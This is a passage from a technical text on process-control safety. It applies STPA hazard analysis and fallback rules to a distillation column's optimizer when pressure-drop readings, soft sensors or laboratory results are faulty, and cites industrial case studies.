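Tests with missing data often evaluate only the prediction. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) feeds learned forecasting models noise, drift, stuck values and gaps, one fault at a time, and deliberately leaves out closed-loop effects. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) hides up to the last 360 time steps of ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide and oxygen readings from a learned plant model and compares the forecasts with and without them. These tests suit the model inside a searched optimizer, but they can't reproduce the frozen pressure drop, where each wrong move makes the next forecast worse.

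A model can also help a controller work through long gaps between reports. *Teamwork without talking* (Dantzer and Kerkez, 2025) simulated a drainage network in which each local controller used predictive control, rather than a learned policy, with an approximate model of the whole network. Control stayed close to that of a fully connected system even when the controllers reported only once every seven days on average.

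Long delays hurt a learned policy much more. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025), a simulated running robot with no added noise scored about 8,160 points at a delay setting of 3, but 3,900 at a setting of 24. In *Enhancing sample efficiency in reinforcement-learning-based flow control* (2026), TD3 found no effective policy for a simulated flow with four sensors. The paper suggests that this was due to the time lag between those sensors and the ones that measured success, and to too little information about the state of the flow. In earlier work it cites, a policy with only two sensors succeeded once it also received past readings and actions.

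Learning can also be combined with ordinary control. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) built a PID controller into the policy for a simulated stirred reactor. The combined policy handled unobserved disturbances better than a policy without a PID controller, and it outperformed a PID controller with fixed settings. MPC doesn't always handle unmodelled effects better than a learned policy. In the vehicle study, an unmodelled slope raised the MPC's average path error from 0.474 to 0.524 m, while the learned policy's stayed at about 0.31 m. In both studies, however, the controllers received correct readings during these tests. A PID layer that gets its temperature from the faulty thermocouple would control the false value as tightly as a correct one.

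## Tracing loss scenarios from bad feedback with STPA

In the previous section, each wrong move on the example column came from a known fault. At a real plant, engineers have to find such faults before the optimizer starts. A list of ways instruments can break would miss some causes, because a gateway that holds its last value can mislead the optimizer while working as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that looks for causes whether or not a component is broken.

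Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe four steps in STPA. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss in worst-case conditions. Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their control actions and the feedback they receive. They then identify the contexts in which each control action would cause a hazard. A control action in such a context is called an unsafe control action. Finally, they look for loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action could occur or why a safe one might not take effect.

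One hazard for the example column is flooding. The table applies STPA's four types of unsafe control action to the optimizer's feed and reflux setpoints.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The optimizer doesn't lower the feed when the column is flooding |
| Provided | **The optimizer raises the feed and reflux setpoints when the column is flooding** |
| Wrong time or order | The optimizer raises the feed before the last increase has taken effect |
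| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The optimizer keeps raising the feed after the pressure drop has passed 27 kPa |

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to describe the context as the actual state of the plant, not the controller's estimate of it. "When the column is flooding" follows this advice. The bold row is traced below. With the pressure drop reading frozen at 22.0 kPa, the column flooded at about 10:32, so the feed increase at 10:35 would be the first to fit that row. The increases at 10:25 and 10:30 fit the last row, so the analysis needs both rows.

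### Four classes of scenario

The handbook leaves analysts fairly free in how they search for scenarios, and some users found this step ad hoc. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sets out a stricter procedure. Analysts write one broad scenario in each of four classes, which differ in where the control loop goes wrong, and look for solutions. They then refine each scenario with more design detail and look for solutions again.

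| Class | General form | On the example column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The feedback shows the context correctly, but the controller still takes the unsafe action | The reading is 40 kPa, and the optimizer raises the feed |
| 2 | The context is real, but the feedback doesn't adequately show it | The column is flooding, and the reading is 22 kPa |
| 3 | The controller doesn't take the action, but the process receives it anyway | The optimizer holds the feed, but an older, higher setpoint reaches the DCS late |
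| 4 | The process doesn't receive the action but behaves as if it had | No setpoint changes, but a valve sticks open and lets in more feed |

An old command can do as much harm as an old reading. Leveson and Thomas describe a military aircraft on which someone in the cockpit ordered the bomb bay door to close while a mechanical interlock held it open. The command was still active several hours later, when a maintenance worker released the interlock and the door closed and killed him. The rest of this section focuses on classes 1 and 2, which cover bad feedback and the misuse of good feedback.

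### Flooding behind a reading of 22 kPa

The class 2 scenario for the bold row has two parts:

- The pressure drop reading doesn't show that the column is flooding.
- The column is actually flooding.

Thomas refines such a scenario by assuming that the feedback path works and asking what input would produce the misleading output. His example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface because sensors in the legs had signalled a touchdown. A working sensor gave that signal whenever it detected enough vibration, so the analyst asks what could make the legs vibrate in the air. One possible cause is the legs unfolding during descent. A calculation of sensor failure rates would miss this cause because no sensor has to fail.

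For the example column, an engineer can ask what input would make a working feedback path report 22 kPa, taking each element in turn from the optimizer back to the column.

| Element | Input that gives an output of 22 kPa | How this can happen while the column floods |
|---|---|---|
| Historian, if the optimizer reads stored points | Readings that rise in a straight line from 22 kPa | Compression stores no new point until the line bends |
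| Gateway | 22 kPa in the last message it received | The link to the DCS is down, and the gateway holds the value |
| DCS input | A typed-in value of 22 kPa | A technician overrode the input during maintenance and didn't remove the override |
| Transmitter | A difference of 22 kPa between its two ports | Liquid has collected in one of the tubes that connect it to the column |
| Column connections | A difference of 22 kPa between the two connection points | The flooded trays are above the upper connection |

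The historian row shows how a harmless setting becomes dangerous. In the frozen-reading example, the true pressure drop rises by about 0.3 kPa a minute. If the optimizer reads a last stored point of 22.0 kPa, it can receive that same number for 27 minutes while the true value climbs to 30 kPa. Flooding then makes the pressure drop jump, which bends the trend line, so the historian stores a new point only after the column has flooded. Many historians also store a point after a set maximum time, which limits the delay if that time is short enough.

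The transmitter row concerns the impulse lines, the thin tubes that carry pressure from the column to the transmitter. The transmitter subtracts the pressure at the top of the column from the pressure at the bottom. If vapour condenses in the upper line and can't drain, the weight of the liquid adds to the top pressure, and the reading falls. If the true pressure drop is 30 kPa, a reading of 22 kPa requires an error of 8 kPa. Liquid butane has a density of about 550 kg/m³, so a column of liquid 8,000/(550 × 9.81) = 1.5 metres high is enough. The error comes from the route of the tubing, and occurs even though the transmitter and tubing are intact.

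Component failures can produce the same reading:

- Dirt blocks the lower impulse line and traps the earlier pressure in it. Since the column runs at a constant top pressure, the reading stays at 22 kPa.
- The transmitter's electronics freeze at 12.8 mA.
- The input card keeps returning its last converted value.
- The network link fails, which is the event that makes the gateway hold its value.

The held value has both kinds of cause, because the link fails while the gateway works as designed. Recording both facts matters more than choosing a label, since a plant can repair the link, change the gateway's behaviour or do both.

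The example column's input register protects against only some of these causes. The age limit detects the historian's old point, because a stored point keeps its original time. The heartbeat detects the held value, and the full status code can reveal the override. Nothing in the register detects liquid in an impulse line or connections in the wrong place, because the DCS still receives a current, changing and apparently healthy signal.

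The pressure drop explains why the optimizer calculates that it has room for more reflux, but not why it adds so much. Explaining the amount requires a second scenario, in which the pentane estimate doesn't show that the column is flooding. A working soft sensor reports 0.8 mol% whenever the effects of its inputs cancel, as they did in the previous section when flooding warmed the tray and the optimizer added reflux.

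No instrument has failed in this scenario either, but the formula doesn't hold in a flooded column. The Mahalanobis distance *D*² is 101 with the tray 4 °C warmer and the reflux-to-feed ratio unchanged, and 109 after the optimizer raises the ratio by 0.08. Both values are far above 9.2, the limit of the soft sensor's validity domain.

Few people know enough to fill in every row of such a table, so Thomas's analysts take the questions to specialists. He gives examples, from a real project, of useful answers that took less than 15 minutes. For the example column, an instrument technician would know how the impulse lines run, and a control engineer would know what the gateway does when it loses its link.

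Thomas also looks for solutions before this refinement, when the scenario is still only "the feedback doesn't show flooding". A second sign of flooding, measured without the pressure-drop instruments, would protect against nearly every row. For instance, a flooding column stores liquid, so for a while less product leaves than feed enters. The flow meters can show this if the difference is large compared with their errors, which added up to 3 t/h in the earlier balance.

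### Correct feedback that the optimizer misuses

In class 1, the optimizer raises the setpoints even though the feedback shows the flooding. Thomas looks for the reason in six places: the controller's responsibilities, decision rule, model of the process, interpretation of inputs, operating mode, and other inputs that conflict with the correct one. For bad feedback, the most useful cases are those where the software misreads, overrides or ignores a correct reading.

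*Misreading* can come from a check that engineers added for safety. Suppose dirt on the trays makes the column flood at 25 kPa instead of 30, and the reading jumps to 40 kPa within a few minutes. A rate-of-change check that allows 0.3 kPa a minute rejects the jump as a measurement fault. If the software then substitutes the last accepted value of 25 kPa, the optimizer calculates 2 kPa of room below the limit and raises the feed. The example register avoids this by allowing no substitute value for the pressure drop. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to systems with machine learning, describes a similar case in which a check on a model's output suppresses correct answers.

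*Overriding* happens when the optimizer gives another input more weight. During flooding, a high pentane estimate is a reason to add reflux, and a high pressure drop is a reason to cut it. If the optimizer can't meet both limits, the penalties in its objective determine which one it breaks. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for every 0.1 mol% above the pentane target and 1 point for every kPa above the pressure drop limit. At 1.2 mol% and 35 kPa, the penalties are 40 points for the pentanes and only 8 for the pressure drop. More reflux then looks worthwhile even if the model predicts that it will add another 10 kPa.

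A controller can also *ignore* a correct reading because other values it uses don't match actual conditions. Leveson and Thomas give the example of TCAS, the system that warns pilots of possible collisions, which starts up with values that assume the aircraft is on the ground, even though pilots can restart it in the air. An optimizer that uses two hours of history has the same weakness if its software fills that history with typical values after a restart. The current reading of 40 kPa is then one real value among many invented ones, and the policy may hardly respond to it.

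The boundary between the classes depends on how the team draws the diagram. A rate check belongs to class 1 if it is inside the optimizer and to class 2 if it is in the gateway. Thomas ends the class 1 analysis at the controller's boundary and traces the source of any misleading input under class 2. The team therefore has to decide which side of that boundary each check and filter is on, or it may leave some out of both classes.

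### A laboratory result that arrives too late

The thermocouple fault from the previous section leads to an unsafe control action of the "not provided" type, in which the optimizer doesn't raise the reflux-to-feed ratio when the butane contains more than 1.0 mol% of pentanes. In the class 2 scenario, the butane contains 1.2 mol% of pentanes, but the newest laboratory result is 0.8 mol%.

Even if the laboratory is working, its normal delay is enough for it to report 0.8 mol% at 10:00 on Monday, because the technician drew that sample just before the thermocouple failed. Old butane left in the sampling line could have the same effect, as could a failed link to the laboratory system, which would leave the previous result in place.

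A controller can form a wrong belief from a correct result. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sorts flawed updates of a controller's belief into the same four types as unsafe control actions. The bias update errors described earlier include all four types.

| Type of flawed update | Example with a laboratory result |
|---|---|
| No update | The software rejects a correct result because it differs too much from the last one |
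| Wrong update | The software compares the 06:00 sample with the 10:00 estimate |
| Update too late | The correction comes 16 hours after the fault |
| Update continues too long | The software applies the same result again in every cycle |

### Placing the soft sensor in the control structure

Early in STPA, control diagrams usually show feedback as a single arrow from the process to the controller. Leveson and Thomas add sensors in the fourth step, when analysts need to know how the plant obtains each piece of feedback. A soft sensor can go in the same place, between the instruments and the optimizer. Leveson notes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that software may now do the work of sensors.

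A single box is enough to represent the soft sensor in the broad class 2 scenario, where the estimate is 0.8 mol% but the butane is at 1.2 mol%. To find the causes, the engineer has to examine the soft sensor's parts. Much like a controller, it has inputs, a calculation and corrections that change over time, so Thomas's controller questions can be applied to each part. This use of the questions is a proposal for the example column and does not come from his slides or the handbook.

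| Part of the soft sensor | Question | Scenario on the example column |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Do they show the actual state of the column? | The thermocouple reads 4 °C low |
| Formula | Does it give the right estimate from correct inputs? | The column floods, and more reflux no longer makes the butane purer |
| Bias | Does it fit the instruments as they are today? | A technician has repaired the thermometer, but the old bias remains |
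| Mode | Is the calculation running normally? | An engineer froze the estimate during a test |
| Output | Does the estimate carry the age and status of its inputs? | The software puts a new time on an estimate from old readings |

Showing the soft sensor's inputs also adds an arrow that a simple diagram leaves out. The soft sensor uses the reflux-to-feed ratio, which the optimizer sets. When the optimizer raises the ratio, the estimate improves within a minute, whether or not the butane does. Part of the feedback therefore bypasses the column, and the optimizer receives its own action back as evidence that it worked. Leveson and Thomas describe a related flaw, in which a controller treats its earlier command as successful, and they consider it especially relevant when no feedback confirms the result. On the example column, only the tray temperature and the laboratory results can show that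 extra reflux has not helped.

The diagram should show the bias update as a separate controller. Its control action is to change the bias, its feedback is the laboratory result, and it can cause harm in the same four ways as any other controller. An engineer who loads new coefficients has even more influence over the soft sensor. Leveson and Thomas warn about similar changes in aircraft, where a manufacturer may update software over the internet without the pilot's involvement. If an engineer retrains the soft sensor, the meaning of the optimizer's feedback changes between one cycle and the next, and the operators should know.

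An incorrect calculated input led to a major outage at Google in 2021. In an article published by USENIX, Google's reliability engineers describe a program that reduced a software service's quota of computing resources when the service consistently used less than its quota. The program got the usage figure from a complicated calculation that combined data from several collectors. For one critical service, the figure was far too low, so the program scheduled a reduction in its quota. The system waited several weeks before applying the reduction as a precaution, but nobody received a message about it, and the outage followed when the reduction took effect.

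The engineers had paid much more attention to the program's decision rule than to the calculation that fed it. They report finding the same imbalance as they analyse more systems with STPA. Hindsight may have made this flaw easier to find, but the parallel with a soft sensor is close. A waiting period or an approval step protects the example column only if someone sees the planned move and has independent evidence to judge it by.

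### From scenarios to requirements

Leveson and Thomas turn each unsafe control action into a constraint by inverting it. Here, the optimizer must not raise the feed or reflux setpoints while the column is flooding. This constraint is correct, but a programmer can't work from it because the optimizer may be unable to detect flooding. The refined scenarios lead to narrower requirements that a plant can test.

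| Scenario | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway holds 22 kPa | No feed increase if the DCS heartbeat hasn't changed since the last cycle | Disconnect the DCS from the gateway |
| Compression hides a steady rise | The optimizer reads live values, not stored points | Send a simulated rise of 0.3 kPa a minute and compare the values at both ends |
| An impulse line blocks | No third feed increase if the first two don't raise the reading | Hold the simulated reading at 22.0 kPa and count the increases |
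| Liquid collects in an impulse line | No feed increase if two transmitters with separate connections differ by more than 1.3 kPa | Subtract 8 kPa from one simulated reading |
| The soft sensor leaves its validity domain | No reflux increase based on an estimate with *D*² above 9.2 | Raise the simulated tray temperature by 4 °C at an unchanged ratio |
| A check rejects a real jump | A rejected high pressure drop blocks feed increases | Make the simulated reading jump from 25 to 40 kPa |
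| The software misuses a laboratory result | Each result corrects the estimate for its own sampling time, and only once | Send the same result twice, 4 hours after sampling |

The numbers come from earlier parts of the example. Two feed increases of 2 t/h should raise the pressure drop by 3 kPa, so a reading that hasn't moved is clearly wrong. Stopping the increases there leaves the true pressure drop at 25 kPa, still below the limit. The 1.3 kPa figure is three times the normal standard deviation of the difference between two transmitters. A blocked line and a line with liquid in it need separate requirements because the liquid causes a constant error of 8 kPa, and the reading still rises with the feed.

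Each requirement also adds something that can go wrong. A rule that blocks feed increases could stay active after the fault has cleared, and a rule that blocks reflux could prevent a correct response to impure butane. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* therefore repeats the STPA process whenever the analysis adds or changes a controller.

### Searching for scenarios by perturbing the inputs

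Thomas's class 1 question, why the controller would make this decision, is hard to answer for a learned policy. An engineer can find the line of ordinary code that rejects a reading, but a neural network has no such line, and its representation of the plant is spread over thousands of numbers. Researchers have adapted STPA to this problem in several ways. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), for example, presents an extension called DeepSTPA.

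Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, search for scenarios by experiment. Their method keeps STPA's losses and hazards but replaces the control structure with a division of the task into phases. It then works in a cycle:

1. Train the policy on the whole task.
2. Test it separately in each phase and write down the unsafe control actions.
3. Perturb the conditions step by step over a grid and record where the policy fails.
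4. Use the failures to set limits on where the policy may operate, or to change its training.
5. Repeat until the policy meets the safety criteria.

The perturbations include random sensor noise, a partly blocked field of view, sensor delays of up to five frames, slow actuators and wind. The demonstration uses a simulated delivery drone that has to fly around a tree, with 20 flights at each wind speed.

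| Wind, m/s | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, 90% of the flights succeeded. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s. The evidence is thin, because 19 successes in 20 flights are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence, and the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres even without wind. The study also gives no results for sensor noise or delay, or for the policy after retraining, so it doesn't show how well the method finds scenarios that start with bad feedback.

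A plant could still use the idea in a simulator, with perturbations that match its own faults. Constant offsets and held readings, the two faults that did the most harm on the example column, aren't on the published list of sensor perturbations. For that column, a grid could combine nine thermocouple errors from −4 to +4 °C, nine holding times for the pressure drop from 0 to 40 minutes, and four laboratory delays from 4 to 16 hours. That gives 324 combinations, or 6,480 runs if each is simulated 20 times. Adding nine possible errors in the reflux meter raises the total to 58,320 runs, so an engineer soon has to choose which combinations matter. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method is computationally demanding and can't guarantee finding every scenario.

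Perturbing the readings also doesn't reveal why one would be wrong. A grid of perturbations can show that the column floods when the pressure-drop reading is stuck at one value for 25 minutes, but only someone who knows the plant can find the compression setting that would cause this. The class 2 analysis therefore has to be done by hand to identify the faults to simulate, and the simulation then shows how the policy responds to them.

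### How well the method works

Thomas lists 14 applications of his procedure, from nuclear plants and aircraft to online software, and reports that each revealed overlooked loss scenarios. Some were serious, including flaws in an aircraft control system that had already passed certification. He reports that the procedure adds rules and takes longer to teach and learn, but that it is unclear whether it takes longer to perform.

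This is encouraging, but Thomas developed the procedure and took part in several of the applications. A second search of the same system, with any method, might also find something new. To judge the procedure, a plant would also need to know how many of the procedure's scenarios were unrealistic and how many real ones it missed.

Comparisons of STPA with older methods have had mixed results. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that STPA had found every scenario found by traditional methods in all the evaluations, plus many more, at much lower cost. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) supports only part of this. It compared STPA with fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident through combinations of failures, and failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each component could fail. STPA was the most effective at identifying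 software safety requirements, but it also took the most time. The participants were 21 students trained in all three methods, so experienced engineers might get different results.

Process plants mostly use HAZOP, in which a team goes through the plant and asks what would happen if conditions deviated from the design, such as no flow in a pipe. Leveson says that the process industry uses STPA less than aviation, car making and defence do, and that very few scientific studies compare it with HAZOP. In many of the published comparisons, the HAZOP team was expert and the STPA team was new to its method.

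Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the best comparison of STPA and HAZOP. Separate expert teams applied the two methods to a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertilizer plant, and neither team knew about an incident that had occurred after the plant started up. The HAZOP produced 436 actions but missed a requirement to cut off a seal gas supply when another unit tripped. The lack of this requirement had contributed to a hydrogen fire. Both methods found ordinary physical causes, such as a blocked valve. The study is relevant because it covers a real process plant with automated and human control, but it covers only one system, and Leveson, who describes it, created STPA.

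Most plants already have a HAZOP of the equipment, which should cover a failed valve or a loss of cooling. An engineer can add to this an STPA of the optimizer's setpoints and feedback paths, including details that may never have come up in the HAZOP, such as a gateway setting or a soft sensor's formula.

STPA doesn't give probabilities. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, not by how often components fail. This suits causes such as compression or a badly routed impulse line, which distort the optimizer's inputs every time the conditions arise, so a failure rate would add little. But engineers with 50 scenarios and money for ten changes still have to choose which scenarios to address. Maintenance records can show how often impulse lines block and links fail, and a simulator can show how long each fault takes to flood the column. Faults that are common,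 act quickly and are missed by every existing check should come first.

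## Setting and testing the rules for doubtful feedback

When a check marks an input as doubtful, the optimizer still has to determine, within its 5-minute cycle, whether to write a setpoint and which one. Each input therefore needs a fallback, which defines what the optimizer does when that input is missing or doubtful. Engineers should choose the fallback in advance, because they will have little time to think when a column is near its limits, and test it like any other control function.

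### Six possible responses

| Response | Safe when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute another reading or an estimate | The substitute uses different instruments and is accurate enough for the limit | The substitute shares the fault, or has no time limit |
| Widen the back-off | The error is random and engineers know its likely size | The reading is frozen or has a large bias of unknown size |
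| Limit the size of moves | Another check will find the fault before small moves add up | Nothing else would find the fault, or the limit also slows corrections |
| Freeze the affected setpoints | The plant is steady and truly within its limits | The column is already flooding, or the feed is changing |
| Retreat to conservative setpoints | Engineers have tested those setpoints, and the units upstream can cope with them | A setpoint that protects one limit endangers another |
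| Hand control to the DCS | Its loops use healthy instruments, and operators are ready to choose setpoints | A loop uses the doubtful reading, or operators are out of practice |

*Substitution* doesn't have to happen all at once. Kettunen and Jämsä-Jounela (2011), in *Data-Based, Fault-Tolerant Model Predictive Control of a Complex Industrial Dearomatization Process*, phase it in with a counter, which rises by one in each time step with a detected fault and falls by one in each step without. The controller then uses

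corrected reading = reading − *L* × (reading − estimate), where *L* = (count − minimum)/(maximum − minimum).

Suppose the example thermocouple reads 4 °C low, other trays provide a correct estimate, and the minimum and maximum counts are 3 and 13. At a count of 8, *L* is 0.5 and the corrected reading is 2 °C low. At 13, the estimate fully replaces the reading. Because the correction is gradual, a brief false alarm does little harm. But at one count a minute, full replacement takes 13 minutes, which is too slow for the pressure drop, because the column can cross its 3 kPa margin in 10 minutes. Kettunen and Jämsä-Jounela tested the method on a simulated process. Their estimates can use past values of the suspect variable, so a slow drift could carry over into them.

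*Move limits* only delay failure. With the pressure drop frozen at 22.0 kPa and feed increases of 2 t/h, the example column flooded 27 minutes after the first wrong move. With increases of 0.5 t/h, it would flood after 107 minutes. The limit should apply only to moves towards danger. If a 2 t/h limit also applied to feed cuts, the optimizer would need six cycles to bring the feed back from 112 to 100 t/h.

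*Freezing* can be unsafe because it holds the optimizer's last setpoints even if they were wrong. At 10:25 in that example, the true pressure drop was 28.0 kPa and the optimizer had just set the feed to 110 t/h. If it froze then, the pressure drop would still rise to 29.5 kPa, barely below flooding. If it froze one cycle later, it would hold the feed at 112 t/h and the column would flood. Once the column has flooded, holding the setpoints keeps it flooded. The software therefore needs evidence from other instruments that the column isn't flooding, such as product flows that match the feed, before it relies on a freeze.

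*Retreating* means moving to setpoints that have worked before. On the example column, these could be a feed of 100 t/h and a reflux of 80 t/h, which gave a pressure drop of 22 kPa. Less feed helps with both limits, while more reflux protects the butane's purity but raises the pressure drop. If the feed is cut from 112 to 100 t/h, the vessel upstream must have room for the extra 12 tonnes an hour. If the column has already flooded, it may need less steam for a while before the trays drain.

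*Handing control to the DCS* often has the same effect as freezing, because the loops hold the last setpoints they received. An engineer can instead configure the DCS to load the retreat setpoints. This matters most when the network fails, because the optimizer then can't send the fallback setpoints. The DCS needs its own timer that starts the fallback if the optimizer stops communicating.

### Calculating the back-off

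For a limit on the high side, the highest safe target is

target = limit − *k* × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the true value and the estimate. For normally distributed errors, *k* = 1.645 keeps the true value below the limit 95% of the time. This is a one-sided figure, because butane that is too pure doesn't break the specification. With a limit of 1.0 mol% and a σ of 0.1, the target is at most 1.0 − 0.16 = 0.84 mol%. If σ doubles to 0.2, the target falls to 0.67 mol%.

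For the example column, σ grows until the next laboratory result arrives, because the soft sensor's bias may be changing. The next table combines the soft sensor's random error of 0.08 mol% with the bias uncertainty from the earlier Kalman filter example.

| Age of the latest sample | σ, mol% | Highest target, mol% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours, result just in | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 16 hours, next result due | 0.13 | 0.79 |
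| 28 hours, one result missed | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| 40 hours, two results missed | 0.16 | 0.74 |

The optimizer's usual target of 0.8 mol% is about right in normal operation. One missed laboratory result lowers the target by only about 0.04 mol%, so when a result is late, widening the back-off loses much less of the optimizer's benefit than switching it off.

At 95%, the butane is above its limit 5% of the time, or 1.2 hours a day, if the optimizer always runs at the target. That may be acceptable if the butane mixes with purer product in a large tank. It isn't acceptable for flooding, where a single excursion stops the separation. Noise alone in the pressure-drop reading, with a standard deviation of 0.3 kPa, would require a back-off of only 0.5 kPa. The example uses 3 kPa because the column needs time to respond after something goes wrong.

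The formula also leaves out faults. A thermocouple that reads 4 °C low adds 0.4 mol% of error, and permanently allowing for that error would push the target down to about 0.4 mol%. A plant can't afford to run that way, so it has to detect and respond to such faults.

### Rules for the example column

The right response depends on which limit the doubtful input protects and how quickly the column can reach that limit. The times in this table are starting points for testing.

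| Doubtful input | Immediate response | If the doubt continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure drop | No increase in feed, reflux or steam | After 10 minutes, retreat to a feed of 100 t/h and a reflux of 80 t/h |
| Tray temperature or pentane estimate | No increase in feed and no cut in the reflux-to-feed ratio | Urgent laboratory sample, then a higher ratio if the pressure drop allows it |
| Feed or reflux flow | Last good value for one cycle | Freeze both setpoints and treat the pentane estimate as doubtful |
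| Laboratory result | Lower pentane target, as in the table above | After 40 hours, treat the pentane estimate as doubtful |
| Heartbeat from the DCS | No new setpoints | The DCS loads the retreat setpoints itself |

If the pressure drop is doubtful and the flow meters suggest that liquid is building up in the column, the feed and steam should come down at once. When several inputs are doubtful at the same time, the pressure-drop rule should take priority, because a flooded column can't make pure butane anyway.

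The software also needs a rule for when to turn the optimizer back on, such as requiring the input to stay good for 30 minutes. Otherwise, an input that alternates between good and bad every few minutes could switch the optimizer on and off all day. When the optimizer restarts, it should begin from the setpoints currently in force. If it uses two hours of history, it also has to wait for enough real readings or mark the gap as missing.

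### What frequent fallback costs

Mohamed, in *Data based distillation column's steam consumption analysis*, studied six months of data from a column that separates acetone from phenol and other components. The column had MPC and an optimizer that set its targets. The system ran fully automatically 85% of the time. For another 14%, it froze the temperature setpoint and adjusted only the reflux and bottoms flows. The acetone composition averaged 4.2% away from its target in fully automatic operation and 18% away when the temperature setpoint was frozen.

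One episode shows how a partial freeze can waste energy. The temperature setpoint was already near its upper limit when the system froze it. The composition then changed, and the column needed a lower temperature. For three days, the MPC increased reflux to cool the column while the temperature loop added steam to hold the frozen setpoint.

Most of these switches followed feed changes, startups or conflicts between limits, and Mohamed found the soft sensor fairly accurate. The case therefore shows the performance lost during the fallback, whatever triggers it, though some of the extra deviation probably came from the disturbances and would have occurred in full operation too.

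A rough calculation for the example column shows how quickly time in fallback can cancel the optimizer's benefit. Suppose the optimizer runs the feed at 106 t/h, operators would run it at 104, and the fallback lowers it to 100. Each hour of normal operation gains 2 tonnes compared with the operators, and each hour of fallback loses 4. If the fallback is active 10% of the time, the plant loses 30% of the gain, and if it is active one-third of the time, the plant loses all of it.

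Fallbacks also burden operators, who must take over a column near its limits, perhaps in the middle of other work. If most fallbacks are false alarms, it is sensible for operators to leave the optimizer off for the rest of the shift, but the plant then loses the whole gain from it. Making the fallback less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but the software would miss more real faults. It is better to match the response to the strength of the evidence, or to suspend only the part of the control that depends on the doubtful input.

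### Partial fallback on a steam generator

The Suncor steam generator described earlier uses the second approach. Its MPC balances the steam quality of six parallel tubes and holds the overall quality below 80%. Qi and colleagues mark a soft sensor as bad in any of three cases:

- One of its input readings has bad status.
- An input or laboratory result is outside the range of the data used to build the model.
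- No laboratory result has arrived for 10 hours. Samples normally come every 6 hours, and the extra time allows for shift changes and more urgent work.

The MPC's response depends on how much information remains.

| Bad soft sensors | What the MPC does |
|---|---|
| One tube | Stops controlling that tube's quality, gives it one-sixth of the total water flow, and recalculates the average from the other five |
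| Three or more tubes | Stops balancing the tubes and gives each one-sixth of the water |
| Overall steam quality | Switches off completely |

When one tube drops out, the MPC still treats its water flow as a known disturbance, so it can allow for it while controlling the others. When three or more drop out, the remaining tubes no longer represent the boiler well. For the last row, the team considered returning only the burner to local control. After discussion with others at the plant, they chose to switch off the whole MPC as a safety precaution.

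With the MPC running, the standard deviation of steam quality fell from 1.35 to 0.25 percentage points. This allowed the average to rise from 75.6% to 77.6% and cut the energy per kilogram of steam by about 1%. Qi and colleagues see enough margin to move closer to 80%. But a steady estimate can still be inaccurate, and the soft sensors for single tubes have error standard deviations of up to 1.18 points. A 95% back-off for the least certain tube is therefore 1.9 points, which puts the highest target near 78%, only about half a point above the present average.

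The published results cover normal control and do not include figures on how often the bad-status rules acted or how well they worked. The rules would miss a reading that freezes at an ordinary value while its status stays good, at least until a laboratory result differs from the soft sensor's estimate.

### Graded responses at Naantali

At the Naantali refinery, the strength of the response depends on how certain the fault is. Analyser results can be 40 minutes apart, so waiting for certainty would let a fault affect the product. The detection system calculates a reliability between 0 and 1 for each suspected fault, and Sourander and colleagues link this value to three responses.

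1. At moderate reliability, the MPC gives the analyser less influence. For the boiling point, it uses a smaller share of each new result to correct its predictions. For the flashpoint, it ignores larger deviations from the setpoint. Both changes have three levels and end automatically if the suspicion passes.
2. At high reliability, the MPC stops using the analyser and relies on its own process model.
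3. If the fault could lead to off-specification product, the MPC also shifts its target by the estimated size of the fault, to undo the effect of the false readings it has already acted on.

An operator has to acknowledge the fault before the system can leave the second or third response. Very large faults are outside this scheme because the MPC already rejects them.

The third response depends on the direction of the error. The solvent has minimum values for its boiling point and flashpoint. If an analyser reads too high, the MPC cools the column and the product's actual values can fall below these minimums. Such product is very difficult to correct by blending, so the refinery may have to reprocess it or sell it as diesel. If the analyser reads too low, the MPC heats the column more than necessary, which wastes energy but keeps the product above the minimums.

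In the test where the team gradually raised the reported boiling point by 4.5 °C, the system reduced the analyser's influence after 72 minutes. The next analyser result raised the reliability, so the MPC stopped using the analyser and shifted its target. This almost completely reversed the drop in column temperature that the false readings had caused. In the flashpoint test, the system reduced the analyser's influence through all three levels and then disconnected it, without shifting the target. The system took 12 minutes to recognize that the team had removed the fault, and the column temperature returned to its original level 8 minutes later.

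Sourander and colleagues report that these responses avoided off-specification product in every case they studied. The MPC's process model kept the column on target for the length of a test, but the model can't account for unmeasured changes in the feed, so its error would grow if the analyser stayed disconnected for days.

A learned optimizer that searches a model can copy the scheme directly by reducing the weight of a suspect reading. A policy that acts without such a search has no weight to reduce, so separate software would have to replace the suspect reading before it reaches the policy, or the policy would need training with a reliability value as an extra input.

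### Human review and limits at ENEOS Materials

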